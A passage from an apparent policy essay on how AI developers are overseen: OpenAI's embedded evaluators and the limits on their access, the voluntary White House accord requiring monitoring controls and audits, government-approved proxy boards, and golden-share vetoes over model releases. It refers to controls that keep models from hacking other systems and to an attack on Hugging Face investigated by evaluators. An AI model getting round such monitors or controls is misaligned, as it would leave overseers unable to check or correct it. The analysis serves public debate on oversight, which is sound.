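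Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) is harsher and objects that OpenAI has the final say on much of what the evaluators investigate. Mother Jones isn't a neutral critic, because its parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but OpenAI acknowledges in its own announcement that METR's assessment will be narrower than METR proposed. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of evaluators but concludes that OpenAI hasn't kept Altman's pledge. He thinks Goodfire's part looks like ordinary contract work.

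The limits on talking to employees matter most. If an employee who isn't on OpenAI's approved list approaches Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any serious conversation. Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. An employee who thinks a manager is hiding a problem is unlikely to come forward on those terms.

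CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees that autumn, two of whom said they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed their account and said all three had broken its rules on sensitive information. Nobody outside can tell who is right, but either way the dismissals could discourage other employees from talking to evaluators.

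Evaluators also have few people. METR and another nonprofit sent three researchers to OpenAI for six days to investigate the Hugging Face attack. The researchers had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they described as much worse than a human researcher's.

OpenAI can also let the pilots lapse. Transluce and OpenAI plan a fuller assessment in early 2027, but they haven't agreed on the details. Even an unpaid evaluator may soften this year's report if it hopes to return next year.

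Evaluators try to protect themselves by making public how companies treat them. Transluce will publish a list of what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes an agreed right to explain the conditions and limits of its work. A company that dismisses its evaluators or restricts what they can see would then have to do so in public. This gives the evaluators some protection as long as customers, investors or officials care enough to react.

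Transluce's agreement also gives the board information that doesn't come from executives. The OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee will receive the complete, unredacted findings, including results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which the public won't see. Transluce can also take complaints straight to the committee, which can halt a release. If the committee reads the reports and acts on them, it and the evaluators could together do what OpenAI's old directors couldn't. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that evaluations may achieve little if they have little influence on a developer's decisions.

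### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It is one page long, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes its four layers:

- Technical controls that monitor models during training and use, and stop them from hacking into other systems.
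- An internal team that checks whether the controls work.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator that checks the same thing.
- An independent committee of the board that receives reports from the team and the auditor and makes sure the company fixes what they find.

In theory, this would give every signatory the kind of safety committee that Boeing's board lacked. Reports to a committee also create a record, which would make it easier for shareholders to sue directors who ignored a clear warning under the duty of oversight.

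But the accord is voluntary and creates no new legal duty (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). It sets no testing method, and no government body chooses the auditors. The companies will meet to work out the standards themselves. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, calls the result a "giant loophole" and asks who audits the auditors. Her question is good, though she runs a firm that sells AI audits and would gain from stricter rules.

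A committee's independence also depends on who elects its members. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg has enough votes to replace any director whose oversight he objects to, and the accord does not change his voting power.

A weak agreement can make a stronger promise easier to forget. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI announced its four evaluators as part of its commitments under the accord. Mowshowitz noticed that the announcement didn't mention Altman's pledge of employee-like access, which the accord doesn't require.

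The federal government has so far asked for little more. In June 2026 Trump ordered a voluntary system for officials to examine advanced models before release. The signed order gives them 30 days, down from 90 in an earlier draft, after the industry objected, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026). State attorneys general mostly act after something has gone wrong, as California's did when he sued OpenAI in November 2026 over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents.

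Amodei had earlier asked for much more than he proposed in September. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that he wanted compulsory testing by qualified outsiders and an agency that could block or withdraw a dangerous model, much as the Federal Aviation Administration can with aircraft. Such an agency would act from outside the company, but governments have also found ways to exercise power inside companies, through their boards or shares.

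### Directors whom the government approves

A company needs a security clearance to work on classified American defence contracts. If a foreign owner could influence the company, the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, part of the Pentagon, won't clear it until the owner gives up enough control.

Under a proxy agreement, the owner keeps its shares and the profits but hands its votes to proxy holders, normally at least three American citizens with security clearances and no earlier ties to the owner or the company. The agency must approve the proxy holders, who join the board and run the company almost as if they owned it. The owner keeps a say in a few matters, such as selling the business, merging it or declaring bankruptcy, and generally can't dismiss a proxy holder without good cause and the agency's consent. The British arms maker BAE Systems has a looser arrangement for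 its American business, in which the foreign parent can have directors on the board but independent directors must outnumber them.

Proxy holders resemble the trustees who elect part of Anthropic's board. In both arrangements, investors supply the money and people without a financial stake have the votes. Unlike the trustees, proxy holders don't choose their successors alone. An outside body with its own staff must approve each successor, and the company must report to that body every year. These requirements address what Karnofsky considered the worst defect of nonprofit boards.

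If the company in the earlier example had such a board, and its chief executive wanted to skip the last six months of tests, the proxy directors could ask the embedded evaluators what they had found and order the company to finish testing. Neither the investors nor the founders could vote the directors out. If the chief executive skipped the tests anyway, the directors could dismiss him.

Employees could still threaten to leave, as OpenAI's did in 2023, but they would have fewer places to go if every large American developer had a proxy board.

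The government would also need something to withhold from companies that refused. A defence contractor accepts a proxy board because it can't do classified work without one. An AI company that makes most of its money from ordinary customers could give up classified contracts instead, so Congress would probably have to make such a board a condition of training or selling the most advanced models.

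Directors who judge a model's safety would also have a harder job than proxy holders. Proxy holders mostly have the fairly clear task of keeping secrets and sensitive technology away from a foreign owner. They must otherwise run the business well, so the owner, the staff and the government usually want the same things. Directors judging safety would have to rely on uncertain evidence when stopping profitable work.

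The choice of agency would matter a great deal. The Pentagon buys AI and has quarrelled with Anthropic over how the military may use it. If it approved the company's directors, it could favour people who would take its side. One safeguard would be to have professional bodies or a court nominate candidates, and let a civilian agency reject them only for stated reasons, such as a conflict of interest. McDonnell and Rozenshtein's idea of letting the government appoint a minority of directors is safer still, but a minority can't stop a release.

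### Golden shares

A golden share gives its holder a veto over a few named decisions. British governments kept such shares in several companies they privatised in the 1980s, including the engine maker Rolls-Royce, mainly to stop foreign buyers from taking control. The OpenAI Foundation's special shares carry some similar vetoes.

The US government took a golden share in US Steel when Japan's Nippon Steel bought the company in June 2025. US Steel needs the government's consent to move its headquarters from Pittsburgh, send production abroad or close certain plants. That September, the company dropped a plan to stop processing steel at its works in Granite City, Illinois, reportedly after the administration threatened to use its veto. So a government with a golden share can change a company's decision without replacing a director.

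An AI developer's certificate of incorporation could bar it from releasing a model above a certain level of capability without the holder's consent. Somebody would have to decide when a model had reached that level. OpenAI itself made that judgement about Astra, but a company that needed consent to release such models would have a reason to judge its next one just below the threshold. Outside evaluators would therefore have to make the judgement, or at least check it.

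The certificate would also have to specify what happens if the government doesn't answer. If silence counts as consent after 30 days, an agency with too few experts will let most models through, but if it counts as refusal, the same agency could hold up harmless models for months. A veto over releases alone would not have covered the attack on Hugging Face, so the veto would also need to cover large training runs and risky tests. That would involve officials much more in the company's daily work.

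A government has one clear advantage over investors as the holder of a veto, since it represents many, though not all, of the people an accident would hurt. In the earlier example, the company's shareholders could expect to gain $17.8 billion from skipping the tests, while everyone else could expect to lose $50 billion. If Americans bore a quarter of that loss, they would lose $12.5 billion, which is less than the shareholders would gain. An American government that cared only about its own citizens, and counted the shareholders as Americans, would therefore approve the release.

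The government might also use the veto for other purposes. The steelworks at Granite City raised no publicly apparent question of national defence, but its workers were voters, which gave the president a political interest in the plant. In 2021, a Chinese state investor took 1 percent of the main Beijing subsidiary of ByteDance, which owns TikTok and develops AI models, and got a seat on the subsidiary's board. A president with a veto over AI models could demand changes to how they answer political questions, or ask for military access in return for consent.

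Lawmakers could limit this by giving the share to an independent agency, restricting it to listed dangers, and requiring the agency to give written reasons that the company can challenge in court. A dispute would delay the company, but the veto is meant to cause delay in cases involving dangerous models. It would be harder to protect the public from a government that never used the share. Trump has praised AI executives for their "tremendous self-policing", and an official who wants a company to move quickly would not use the share to delay it.
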